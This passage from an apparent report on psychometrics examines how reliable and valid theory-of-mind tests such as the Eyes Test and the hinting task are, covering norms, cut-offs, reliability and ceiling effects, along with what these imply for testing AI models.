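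SCOPE compared many tests on the same people. To narrow down 174 nominations, the organisers favoured tests that more than one expert had named and whose original papers attracted the most citations per year, which gave popular tests an advantage. A panel then rated a shortlist on reliability, validity, practicality and other features, and met to discuss the ratings on which members disagreed. Eight tests advanced, including the Trustworthiness Task, even though it was among the worst-rated for reliability and for two kinds of validity. The faux pas test did not advance, and the panel had rated it among the worst for repeated use. The Strange Stories did not reach the discussion.

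*Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation: Results of the Initial Psychometric Study* reports the first trial of eight social cognition tests, which were given to 179 outpatients with schizophrenia and 104 healthy people. The hinting task and an emotion test did best, three others needed more work, and three did poorly, including the Trustworthiness Task.

For the final study, reported in *Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation*, Pinkham, Harvey and Penn (2017) replaced the three weakest tests and modified others. They then tested 218 patients and 154 healthy controls twice, two to four weeks apart. They wanted a correlation of at least 0.6 between the first and second scores, few scores at the very top or bottom of the scale, and some relationship with patients' ability to function. They also preferred tests that took less than ten minutes and that participants found pleasant. They gave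 less weight to internal consistency and to the gap between patients and controls.

| Test and material | Retest correlation, patients | Retest correlation, controls | Patient–control gap ($d$) | Minutes (patients) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting task | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 7 | Acceptable |
| Bell Lysaker Emotion Recognition Task (videos of an actor) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 10 | Acceptable |
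| Penn Emotion Recognition Test (photographs of faces) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 8 | Acceptable |
| Eyes Test | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 7 | Reservations |
| TASIT | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 19 | Reservations |
| Intentionality Bias Task (was an action deliberate?) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 5 | Reservations |
| Mini Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity (two-second clips of a woman) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 12 | Not recommended |
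| Social Attribution Task (moving shapes) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | Not recommended |

The three project leaders reached these verdicts without an outside panel, and the verdicts make sense only in light of the purpose. The Eyes Test had better retest correlations than the hinting task and separated patients from controls more clearly. But its scores correlated with vocabulary (0.63 in patients and 0.47 in controls), even though the researchers had put definitions of the words on the screen. It also added nothing to the other tests' prediction of how patients function. The hinting task did add to that prediction, and its scores correlated at 0.40 with a test of practical skills, such as handling money, and at 0.44 with a role-play of social situations.

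Among healthy controls, however, the hinting task's retest correlation of 0.51 missed the project's own benchmark. This mattered little for trials in patients, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to compare a model with healthy people. Even for patients the verdict depends on where the bar is. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, a meta-analysis, puts the task's pooled retest correlation in schizophrenia at 0.65 and classes it as not acceptable. (A stricter scoring key, which *Measuring mentalizing* compares with the original one, did not improve retest reliability.)

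Social cognition scores are also less closely linked to daily life than the role-play result suggests. In the final study, they together explained 31% of the variation in role-play performance but only 6% in real-world functioning, as rated by people who knew the patients. Deste, Vita and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic Symptoms and Social Cognition Predict Real-World Outcomes in Patients With Schizophrenia*, merged data from the two SCOPE trials and found that hinting scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with ratings of 361 patients' relationships, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was somewhat higher for the emotion test with videos, at 0.22. Ratings by friends and relatives are noisy, so the true correlations may be higher.

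Researchers have reassessed tests for other populations rather than assume that SCOPE's recommendations apply to them. *Psychometric Evaluation of Social Cognitive Measures for Adults with Autism* (Morrison, Pinkham and colleagues, 2019) evaluated 11 tests with 103 autistic adults and 95 controls. *Evaluation of Social Cognition Measures for Japanese Patients with Schizophrenia* describes a new panel that considered tests for use in Japan. *Harmonizing cross-cultural and transdiagnostic assessment of social cognition by expert panel consensus* (Pinkham, Hajduk and Ziermans, 2025) looked for tests that would work across cultures and diagnoses. For that study, 98 experts from 25 countries nominated 81 tasks, and the panel judged that 50 had adequate psychometric properties.

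### From a normative sample to a score

SCOPE's controls show how patients differ from healthy people on average, but a clinician assessing one patient needs norms. The mini-SEA, a French test that Mulet-Perreault's team adapted for Quebec, has norms from 171 French speakers aged 50 to 89. It combines faux pas stories with 35 photographs of facial expressions, and each part counts for 15 of the 30 points.

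This sample does not represent everyone of that age. Because the aim is to describe healthy performance, the researchers excluded people with a history of stroke or psychosis, among other conditions, and anyone who scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the norm on a brief cognitive test. The sample also differs from the population in ways they did not intend. For example, 80% of the men had at least 13 years of schooling, compared with 37% in the province.

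The simplest way to account for age is to stratify, or publish separate norms for each age band. *Validation of the Cognitive-Emotional Perspective Taking test in patients with neurodegeneration*, for example, gives results for people up to 45, from 46 to 70, and over 70. But banding can leave few people in each group (only 11 people over 70 took one part of that test), and adding bands for schooling makes the groups smaller still. A patient's standing may also jump when a birthday moves them into the next band.

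Regression avoids this by using the whole sample to estimate how scores change with age, schooling and sex. For the mini-SEA total, the expected score is

$$25.373 + 0.110 \times \text{schooling} - 0.035 \times \text{age} - 0.541 \times \text{sex},$$

with schooling and age in years, and sex equal to 1 for men and 0 for women. Suppose a 70-year-old man with 12 years of schooling scores 20. The equation predicts $25.373 + 1.320 - 2.450 - 0.541 = 23.70$ for someone like him. Healthy people typically miss their predicted scores by 1.985 points, so his z score is

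$$z = \frac{20 - 23.70}{1.985} = -1.86,$$

or about the 3rd percentile if these errors follow a bell curve. Compared with the whole sample, which averaged 24.28 with a standard deviation of 2.02, he would get −2.12. A 55-year-old woman with 18 years of schooling and the same score of 20 gets −2.73, because the equation expects 25.43 from her.

The adjustment is given to three decimal places, which overstates its precision. Age, schooling and sex together explained only 5% of the variation in total scores. The team's rule was to keep predictors with a p-value below 0.10, but they kept sex, which had a p-value of 0.107 and changes a man's z score by 0.27. Retest reliability is a bigger concern. Among 30 people who took the mini-SEA again after three to four months, their two total scores correlated at only 0.51, so the man's result could easily look less alarming on another day.

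Regression results can be converted into simple point adjustments, which saves clinicians from working through a formula. Baksh and colleagues add one point to the score for inferring thoughts, which is out of 30, for people aged 78 or over and subtract one for people aged 18 to 22. Their estimates come from only 91 people, though. When scores don't follow a bell curve, test makers usually publish percentiles instead. On the faux pas part of the mini-SEA, for example, the median is 32 out of 40 and the 5th percentile is 25.

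### Where to draw the line

Clinicians commonly set the cutoff for impairment at the 5th percentile, or at 1.5 or 2 standard deviations below the mean. If healthy people's scores follow a bell curve, 5%, 6.7% and 2.3% of them fall below these cutoffs, respectively. The man with a z score of −1.86 counts as impaired under the first two cutoffs but not the third. Without the adjustment for age, schooling and sex, he would count as impaired under all three.

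A strict cut-off wrongly flags fewer healthy people but misses more patients. On the faux pas stories, the 20 people with Alzheimer's disease averaged 25.1, almost exactly the 5th percentile of the healthy sample, so a cut-off there would probably miss around half of them. The cut-off is also uncertain, because in a sample of 168 only about eight people score below the 5th percentile. Some Italian test makers allow for this uncertainty by calculating tolerance limits. *The False Recognition Test* explains the method for a memory test: adjust the scores for age and schooling, rank them, and place the cut-off with a margin for sampling error. *The 36-Item Yoni Task* (Isernia, Rossetto and colleagues, 2024) provides grids for making similar adjustments to scores on a theory of mind test, based on data from 318 healthy people.

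The choice of normative sample can matter as much as the cut-off. *Regression-Based Normative Data for Independent and Cognitively Active Spanish Older Adults* compares two sets of norms on the same 118 people, using five language measures and a cut-off near the 10th percentile for both sets. Under an existing set of Spanish norms, 14% had at least one low score, compared with 28% under norms from cognitively active older adults.

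Norms and items also go out of date. In Quebec, 47% of people aged 45 to 54 have at least 13 years of schooling, compared with only 22.5% of those over 75, so the next generation of 75-year-olds will have more schooling than today's. Mulet-Perreault's team renamed a three-year-old character called Céline because Quebecers think of it as an old person's name.

### What carries over to AI

Anyone who tests a model should standardize the administration just as strictly, because small changes in presentation can affect scores. When Wang and colleagues put their marking task into XML, a format that labels each part of the text, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82% to 84%. The rules should also cover follow-up questions. Strachan's study gave models no second cue on the hinting task, so they took a different test from the one clinicians score out of 20.

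Keeping test items secret matters more for models than for patients. Clinicians request the Edinburgh test and the mini-SEA materials from the researchers, which makes it harder for patients to rehearse. Models are trained on published text, which may include any item that is online. The Birmingham paper prints the earplugs story and much of its marking scheme, and the team planned to release the full dataset. That helps research on automated scoring but makes the stories less useful for testing later models.

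AI evaluators could also borrow the practice of stating what a norm is for. SCOPE evaluated tests for use in schizophrenia treatment trials. Its leaders marked TASIT down partly because it takes 18 minutes, which is no obstacle for a model, even though it separated patients from controls better than any other test in the study. A project choosing tests to compare models with healthy adults would look at the controls' retest correlations rather than the patients'.

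The cut-offs carry over less well to AI models because they were designed to detect impairment. A model that scores above the 5th percentile has done better than the lowest-scoring healthy people, but this doesn't show that it performs as well as a typical person.

Adjusting for age and schooling is even harder to justify. Clinicians do it to separate illness from ordinary ageing and lack of education, but a model has no age or schooling. A score of 26 on the mini-SEA gives a z score of 1.6 if the model is entered in the equation as an 80-year-old man with seven years of schooling, and 0.03 if it is entered as a 50-year-old woman with a doctorate.

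## How reliable and valid are the tests when people take them?

Norms turn a score into a percentile, but they don't establish that the score is reliable or valid. If the same person would score quite differently next week, or if the test measures vocabulary as much as social understanding, the percentile is less informative than it looks. Most of the evidence on both problems concerns the Eyes Test, which researchers have used in more than 1,500 studies and translated into at least 39 languages.

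### How far chance can move a score

Psychologists estimate reliability mainly through internal consistency and test-retest reliability. Internal consistency, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, is the extent to which people who get one item right are likelier to get the others right in the same sitting. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from two sittings. Lucky guesses lower both figures, but a bad night's sleep before one sitting lowers only test-retest reliability, because it affects all the items in that sitting alike. A long gap between sittings also gives people time to change, which can make a test seem less reliable than it is.

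Reliability determines the standard error of measurement, which is how far a person's score typically lies from the average they would get over many hypothetical sittings (their "true score"). Suppose that each observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an independent error $E$. The variances then add up:

$$\sigma_X^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2.$$

Reliability, $r$, is the true-score share of the total, $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. The error share is therefore $1 - r$, and the square root of the error variance is

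$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - r}.$$

With a typical standard deviation of 3.6 points and a reliability of 0.70, the conventional minimum, the Eyes Test would have a standard error of $3.6 \times \sqrt{0.30} = 1.97$ points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of a person's scores fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, of their true score. Someone with a true score of 27, close to the average in many samples, would usually score between 23 and 31, which are at about the 13th and 87th percentiles in a bell-shaped population.

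Comparisons between two people are noisier still, because both scores contain error. Their scores have to differ by more than $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.97$, or about 5.5 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation. Very high scores also tend to be partly due to luck. If the population averages 27 and someone scores 34, the best estimate of their true score is $27 + 0.70 \times 7$, or about 32.

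Fernández-Abascal, Cabello and colleagues (2013), in *Test-retest reliability of the 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes' test*, gave a Spanish version to 358 psychology undergraduates twice, a year apart. The average barely moved, from 27.18 to 27.24, so the students don't seem to have learned the answers. Individual scores moved a lot more, with agreement of 0.63 between sittings and a 95% range for individual changes of about 6 points in either direction. The researchers call the test reliable and stable over a year, which is fair for the group average, but a student who scored 27 the first year could plausibly score 21 or 33 the second. Some of that movement may be real change, but the study can't separate it from noise.

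### Do the 36 items measure one thing?

Adding up item scores on the Eyes Test makes sense only if the items depend on a common ability. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) examined this in nine existing non-clinical datasets, each with 558 to 9,267 people. It used factor analysis to see whether a few underlying factors could account for the correlations between items.

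A model with a single factor fit poorly on an index that measures how much better a model does than one in which the items are unrelated. By convention, the index should exceed 0.95, but it ranged from 0.46 to 0.86. A model with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions did only slightly better, although at least 170 studies have calculated such subscores. Two other indices looked acceptable in most of the datasets, but they overstate how well a model fits when items barely correlate. Here, the average correlation between items was 0.12 in the median dataset. For 12 of the 36 items, the common factor explained less than a tenth of the variation in answers.

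Higgins and colleagues also looked for other groupings of the items and found none that held up across datasets. They provisionally prefer the single factor, mostly because the test's makers intended one and nothing else fits better.

Internal consistency looked healthier. Alpha ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 and reached the conventional 0.70 in six of the nine datasets, though three of the six only just got there. Alpha can be respectable even when items hardly agree, because it rises with the length of the test. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$, the standardized version is

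$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

*A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) found an average correlation of only 0.08 between the test's items among 484 Americans. The formula for estimating reliability from the number of items and their average correlation gives 0.76 for the test's 36 items, close to the paper's estimate of 0.75 by a related method. Ten items with the same average correlation would have a reliability of 0.47.

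Olderbak's team therefore used a search algorithm to find ten items that correlate more strongly with each other. These had an average correlation of 0.18 and a reliability of 0.70, and they did about as well in a second sample of 210 people. The improvement may not hold with more common methods. In a dataset of more than 17,000 people, Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024), in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, found an alpha of 0.57 for the ten-item form and 0.74 for the full test. The two teams' figures aren't strictly comparable, because Olderbak's method estimates correlations between graded tendencies assumed to underlie the right and wrong answers, which are higher than correlations between the item scores themselves. Still, a researcher who wants to rank people should probably keep all 36 items.

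Careless participants might explain some of the weak structure, since many of the nine samples came from the internet, but datasets that screened for attention did not consistently have higher alphas. Alpha was 0.85 in two datasets, one that excluded people who failed attention checks and one that had no such checks. Two others that excluded these people had alphas of only 0.70 and 0.73. Careless answering can even raise alpha, because a few people who click at random will get most items wrong, which makes the items appear more consistent with each other.

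The nine samples were convenience samples, mostly of white people. But Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a large, demographically representative American sample in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties*.

Reliability estimates for the Eyes Test vary too much between studies for one study to rely on another's. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, summarise a review of 1,461 studies that used the test. Alphas from 132 of those studies ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, and 58% of the estimates were below 0.70. Most of the 1,461 studies reported no evidence on reliability or validity.

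Meta-analyses give more moderate averages. Kittel, Olderbak and Wilhelm (2021), in *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, pooled 61 studies with 8,611 people and got an alpha of 0.73. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* gives a lower figure, 0.65, for people without a diagnosis. Kittel's team included studies that mixed patients with healthy people. This spreads scores out and can raise reliability, although the team found no significant effect of the proportion of patients. The lower figure seems more relevant for comparing models with ordinary adults. It implies a 95% band of slightly more than 4 points either way, at the same standard deviation of 3.6.

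### Reading eyes or reading words

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. The main concern with the Eyes Test is that it may measure vocabulary, which was one reason for the reservations about it in SCOPE.

Olderbak and colleagues estimated that the ability behind their ten-item form correlates with the ability behind a synonym test at 0.49 in one sample and 0.62 in the other. The corresponding correlations for a test of recognising emotions in faces were only 0.34 and 0.29. Across studies, Kittel and colleagues found a much weaker link with vocabulary, at 0.25, or 0.32 after an apparent correction for measurement error. The size of the link therefore depends a lot on the sample and the vocabulary test, and Olderbak's results are at the high end.

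Even on a good test, we should expect scores to be somewhat related to vocabulary, because children's language ability predicts their later performance on theory of mind tasks. Hard words in the test may strengthen this link a little. When Kim and colleagues made a version with simpler words, its scores were slightly less related to vocabulary.

Test takers may also rely heavily on the answer options, when they are supposed to rely on the photographs. Higgins and colleagues describe an experiment that showed people the same 36 photographs without any words and asked them to supply their own. Fewer than 10% of the answers were similar in meaning to the official one, and only about 40% matched it in being positive, negative or neutral. When given four options, test takers can rule out implausible words and guess among the rest. This requires some knowledge of faces, but also vocabulary and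 reasoning, and a sum score can't show how much of each a person used.

### The case for keeping the test

In The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, the critics call for researchers to abandon the test. Murphy and Hall defended it in a 2024 paper. According to the critics' reply, *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2025), Murphy and Hall object that the critics confuse poor reporting with poor validity, and that they give too much weight to how the items relate to each other and too little to how scores relate to other things.

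The first objection is right that a study that omits its alpha may still have a good one, but it doesn't apply to the nine datasets, because Higgins's team calculated those figures itself. The second objection is stronger. A total score can be useful even when its items correlate weakly, just as an exam can identify good students even if no two questions have much in common. Clinical groups do score lower on average, and retest correlations of around 0.7 in people without a diagnosis show that the scores reflect something stable about the person. It is still unclear whether this is theory of mind.

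Some structural evidence is also favourable. *Development and validation of the Korean version of the Reading the Mind* (Lee, Nam and Hur, 2020) reports that the model with positive, negative and neutral factors fitted well among 200 young adults, and that retest reliability over four weeks was good. The sample is much smaller than those in Higgins's study. Researchers can also interpret the same kind of validity evidence in opposite ways. Lee's team found no significant correlation with self-reported cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel, as opposed to sharing it) and took this as a sign that the test measures something distinct. Olderbak's team had used the same kind of questionnaire to check for agreement, so they would have counted a correlation in the test's favour.

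The strongest evidence in the test's defence comes from Kim's team, who tried to rebuild it with different faces. They filmed professional actors of various ages and races, each acting out a mental state word from a card they held, and made 109 candidate items from the films. They avoided sexualised words such as "flirtatious" and used only words that an American fifth-grader could read. After trying the items on more than 8,000 people, they kept 37. The final version had an alpha of 0.71 among 9,295 people.

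Another 2,515 people then took either two halves of the same test or half of each. The two halves of the original correlated at 0.45, and the two halves of the new version at 0.43. If both tests measure the same thing, a half of one should correlate with a half of the other at about 0.44, since noise affects all the correlations equally. The actual correlations were 0.41 and 0.39. Dividing their average by 0.44 to correct for noise gives about 0.91, so the tests share nearly everything that either measures reliably, and what the Eyes Test measures doesn't depend on one particular set of magazine photographs.

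However, this agreement was partly built in, because the researchers favoured items that correlated with a short form of the original and took all the answer options from the original. A test built this way will tend to inherit any faults that don't come from the photographs. The half-test correlations are also lower than the alphas would suggest. The standard formula for doubling the length of a test, $2r/(1+r)$, gives full-length reliabilities of about 0.62 and 0.60.

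On the new version, participants of European ancestry outscored others by 7.1 percentage points on European faces and by 4.1 points on other faces. The all-white photographs in the original therefore probably account for part of the racial gap in scores, but much of the gap remains.

### The reliability paradox

The Eyes Test is one of the more stable measures. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* gives the following averages for people without a diagnosis, with the number of studies in brackets.

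| Test | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Faux pas test | 0.89 (5) | none reported |
| Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition | 0.78 (2) | 0.89 (1) |
| TASIT, part three (videos of lies and sarcasm) | 0.73 (5) | 0.62 (3) |
| Social Attribution Task (moving shapes) | 0.72 (3) | 0.55 (1) |
| Short Story Task (questions on a Hemingway story) | 0.66 (4) | none reported |
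| Eyes Test | 0.65 (31) | 0.71 (5) |
| Hinting task | 0.55 (8) | 0.53 (4) |

The high figure for the faux pas test has a wide margin of error, from 0.73 to 0.96. It may also be inflated, because each story has several questions, and someone who misses the faux pas is likely to get the follow-up questions wrong too.

The hinting task was SCOPE's top choice for trials in schizophrenia, but it does worst here. It was significantly less reliable in healthy people than in patients, on both measures. The same property can make a test work well for one purpose and ruin it for another. Hedge, Powell and Sumner called this the "reliability paradox" in a 2018 paper of that name. They studied laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Nearly everyone slows down when the word spells a different colour, so studies consistently find the effect.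 But when the researchers retested people on seven such tasks, reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82 and were low for most tasks.

This is because reliability depends on how much people differ, as it did for the city's adults and the students on the invented test. If chance errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is $4/(4+1) = 0.80$ in a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, but $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.20$ in a group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of measurement is 1 point in both groups, so the test measures each person equally precisely, but people in the second group differ too little for it to tell them apart well. Experimenters like tasks on which everyone behaves alike because the average effect is easier to detect, but those tasks are the worst at ranking people.

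Item 18 in the Spanish study is an example. About 95% of the students got it right in each year, and 330 of the 358 were right both times or wrong both times. But about 328 would have matched even if the second answer had been unrelated to the first, and the correlation between years was only 0.10. Item 1, which about a third of the students got wrong the first time, had a correlation of 0.39.

Across the meta-analysis as a whole, the Eyes Test and TASIT were also more reliable in samples whose scores were more spread out. Low reliability in healthy adults may therefore mean that the test is noisy, that the people are alike, or that they differ in ways the items are too easy to reveal. In all three cases, the test ranks people poorly. A false belief task that almost every adult passes is good evidence that adults understand false beliefs, and a model that passes it has done what adults ordinarily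 do, but the task cannot be used to assign the model a percentile.

### Do tests of theory of mind agree with each other?

If several tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should do well on the others, but the evidence that they do is thin. For the Eyes Test, Olderbak and colleagues list three studies that found a relation with the Strange Stories or the faux pas test and two that found none. Hayward and Homer (2017) gave several advanced tests to older children and adolescents and could not find a clear common element among the tests. Warnell and Redcay (2019) found minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in both children and adults.

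An obvious reply is that noisy tests can't correlate strongly with anything. If two abilities correlate at $r_{\text{true}}$, and the tests of them have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, the expected correlation between scores is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.65 for the Eyes Test and 0.55 for the hinting task, the two tests would correlate at only 0.60 (the square root of the product of their reliabilities) even if they measured exactly the same ability. An observed correlation of 0.3 would therefore imply a true correlation of 0.5. A researcher who doesn't correct for unreliability will underestimate how much the tests have in common.

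But noise explains only part of the disagreement. Kittel's team found that the Eyes Test correlated with other theory of mind tests at 0.29 on average. The corrected figure is 0.39, which means that they share about 15% of their reliable variation. The Eyes Test's corrected correlation with emotion recognition is higher, at 0.48, and the one with vocabulary, at 0.32, isn't much lower. Kim's two versions show what agreement looks like when tests of similar reliability do measure the same thing, and 0.39 is a long way from 0.91. (They also share a format, which helps. Tests that use different materials would agree somewhat less even if they measured one ability.)

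Mayn and Demberg cite a more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.49 between the Eyes Test and the Short Story Task, which use very different materials. The margin of error runs from 0.28 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be close to Kittel's average or more than double it.

Another reply is that theory of mind may be several abilities, in which case nobody should expect the tests to agree. *Measurement of mentalizing* (2025), a systematic review, treats it as multidimensional and as varying between relationships, and the Mind-space theory makes a similar prediction. This seems plausible, and it fits the weak correlations at least as well as the idea that the tests are bad. But it should also predict that tests of the same component agree closely, because otherwise it could explain any pattern of results.

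Results from the Eyes Test give little support to the idea that theory of mind is several abilities. Higgins's team looked for several factors and found no stable set. Olderbak's team found that five factors fitted their data, but 9 of the 36 items belonged to none of them, the factors were almost unrelated to each other, and no theory had predicted them. Even if the idea holds for other tests, it would mean that a single test can show only whether a person or a model is above or below average at the component it measures, not at theory of mind as a whole.

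Another explanation, from Quesque and Rossetti (2020), is that many of the tests don't require theory of mind at all. They propose two criteria. A task should be impossible to pass by simpler means, such as learned associations, and it should force test takers to keep another person's mental state apart from their own. The story of the boy and the cupboard meets the second criterion because the test taker knows where the object is and the boy doesn't. If both knew, the test taker could answer correctly from their own point of view alone.

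The Eyes Test fails both criteria. Test takers might answer from a learned association between a certain narrowing of the eyes and the word "suspicious", and nothing in the task contrasts their own state of mind with that of the person in the photograph. The meta-analysis on reliability applies the criteria to 28 tasks and versions of tasks, and counts 16 that meet both, including the hinting task, the faux pas test and the Strange Stories. Seven, mostly cartoons and comic strips, meet only the first. Five meet neither, and all of these except the Eyes Test use moving shapes.

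These judgments are about what a task demands in principle, so they don't guarantee that it measures anything well in practice. The hinting task meets both criteria but has the lowest reliability in the table above, while the Eyes Test meets neither and has more stable scores. Choosing tests by reliability alone may therefore produce good measures of something other than theory of mind, and choosing them by these criteria alone may produce tests that can't rank ordinary adults. The film-based Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition does well on both reliability and the criteria, though each of its reliability figures comes from at most two studies.

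### Social behaviour outside the test

A test that doesn't agree with other tests could still be worth using if it predicted how people get on socially. But Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), who dispute the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, collected many cases in which theory of mind tasks were not related to autistic traits, empathy, social interaction or each other. In the SCOPE data, hinting scores were also almost unrelated to patients' relationships.

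Kim and colleagues compared Eyes Test scores in the general population with scores on a questionnaire about communication skills. Each half of the original and multiracial versions correlated with the questionnaire at between 0.12 and 0.14. These correlations are again low partly because of noise. Given reliabilities of 0.44 for a half-test and 0.74 for the questionnaire, the true correlation would be about 0.23, which is still small. The team considers this normal for questionnaires, because people judge their own abilities badly. In a meta-analysis they cite, people's ratings of their own memory correlated at 0.15 with their performance on memory tests. The low correlation is therefore only weak evidence for or against the Eyes Test.

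Studies that measure what people do are more informative. Mayn and Demberg had 167 people play a game in which they guessed which of three objects an earlier player had supposedly meant by a symbol for a colour or a shape. Suppose the symbol stands for red, and the objects are a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle. The players know that the sender had a symbol for triangles but none for squares. The red square is the better guess, because a sender who meant the red triangle could have sent the triangle symbol. People with higher combined scores on the Eyes Test and the Short Story Task drew such inferences more often, and the effect was about as large as that of logical reasoning, which the analysis controlled for. Together, the two tests seem to measure something that people use to work out what others mean, at least in this game. Because the researchers combined the scores, the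 result can't show how much the Eyes Test contributed.

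## What happens when most people score near the maximum?

One reason tests rank healthy adults badly is that many are too easy for them. As an extreme example, suppose equally able people take a ten-item test, and each has a 97% chance of getting any item right. The chance of a perfect score is $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. The chance of exactly one mistake is $10 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^9$, or about 23%, since the mistake can be on any of the ten items. The average score is 9.7, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.97 \times 0.03} = 0.54$.

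| Score | Share of people | z score | Share at or below this score | Share at or below this z on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.7% | +0.56 | 100% | 71% |
| 9 | 22.8% | −1.30 | 26.3% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 3.2% | −3.15 | 3.5% | 0.08% |
| 7 or lower | 0.3% | −5.0 or lower | 0.3% | under 0.001% |

One error puts a test taker 1.3 standard deviations below the average. Two errors give a z score of −3.15 and put them in the lowest 3.5%. A psychologist who converted that z score to a percentile by assuming a normal distribution would think the result about 40 times rarer than it is.

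Everyone in the example is equally able, so all of the variance in scores comes from chance and reliability is zero. A person who slipped twice today is as likely as anyone else to get full marks tomorrow.

Real people differ, but a test this easy would barely show it. Someone who fails 0.5% of items in the long run gets full marks 95% of the time, compared with 74% for someone who fails 3%. The second person makes six times as many mistakes, but the first is only 1.3 times as likely to get full marks.

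### Comparing a model with people at the ceiling

A model that answers all ten items correctly ties with 74% of people, but ten correct answers are weak evidence of high accuracy, so the tie doesn't show that the model is as good as they are. It might be much better than a typical person, or much worse, since a test taker who fails a quarter of such items in the long run still gets full marks about once in 18 attempts.

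Small gaps, however, can look very large. Suppose the model averages 9.0 over many runs. It makes seven more mistakes per hundred questions than people do, but dividing the gap of 0.7 points by the standard deviation of 0.54 gives a $d$ of 1.3. That is larger than the gap between patients and controls on any test in SCOPE's final study. Among the invented city's adults, whose standard deviation was 3, the same gap would be less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

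A model also can't score above the median person on this test, because the median person already has full marks. A model with a perfect score gets a z score of 0.56 and outscores only 26% of the sample, however able it is. Testing more people or adding more runs would make the averages more precise but wouldn't raise the maximum score.

### Ceilings in published tests

Ceiling effects are common. In *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024) reviewed 75 measures used to study differences between healthy adults. They counted an average above 85% of the maximum as a ceiling effect, a more lenient threshold than the usual 80%. Among the measures with enough data, 49% had a ceiling effect on at least one of their scores, including the Strange Stories and the faux pas test. Only 26 of the 75 were designed to detect individual differences, while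 more than half were designed to tell groups apart.

Whether a test has a ceiling depends on who takes it. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, a meta-analysis of tests that use drawings, defined a ceiling as an average score of at least 80%. On four of the tests, 87% to 95% of results from healthy groups met that definition, compared with 37% to 50% of results from clinical groups.

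In *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS*, Trognon, Koïdé and colleagues (2026) report an even more extreme case from norming a French test battery. In one part, people identify the emotion in 60 faces, ten of which show joy. The 134 adults under 60 averaged 9.94 on the joyful faces, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so a single mistake gives a z score of −2.8, which would count as an impairment under any of the usual cut-offs. All 21 older adults got full marks, so their standard deviation is zero and a z score can't be calculated. The team provides percentiles instead, which avoid the absurd z scores but can't separate people who are tied.

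A test can still detect impairment when most healthy people score near the maximum. If patients had a 70% chance of getting each of the ten items right, a cut-off at 8 or below would detect 85% of them and wrongly flag only 3.5% of healthy people, even though the test can't rank healthy people. Easy items may even make a low score easier to interpret, because differences in vocabulary or schooling among healthy people matter little when nearly all of them pass.

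The ceiling makes it hard for clinicians to measure improvement. In one treatment study that *Measuring mentalizing* cites, 57% of participants scored in the normal range on the hinting task before treatment, which left them little room to improve.

### Stricter scoring

The easiest remedy is to keep the items and score the answers more strictly, as SCOPE did with the hinting task. In one item, Patsy gets off a train with three heavy suitcases and remarks to John, who is standing behind her, that they are a nuisance. Under the original key, any answer saying that Patsy would like help earns both points. SCOPE's key also requires the answer to say that she wants John to help her.

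SCOPE's examiners had written down people's answers word for word, so it was possible to score the same answers both ways. For *Measuring mentalizing*, three raters who had not been trained on the stricter key marked them by the original one. The main analysis covered 397 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 300 controls. These are the results from their first visit, along with the correlation between the two visits:

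| | Patients, original key | Patients, strict key | Controls, original key | Controls, strict key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average out of 20 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| People with a perfect score | 30 | 3 | 58 | 15 |
| People with 17 or more | 189 | 90 | 235 | 135 |
| Internal consistency | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Retest correlation | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

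The strict key reduced the ceiling effect, cutting the share of controls with a perfect score from 20% to 5%. But reliability did not improve, and the patients' retest correlation fell significantly.

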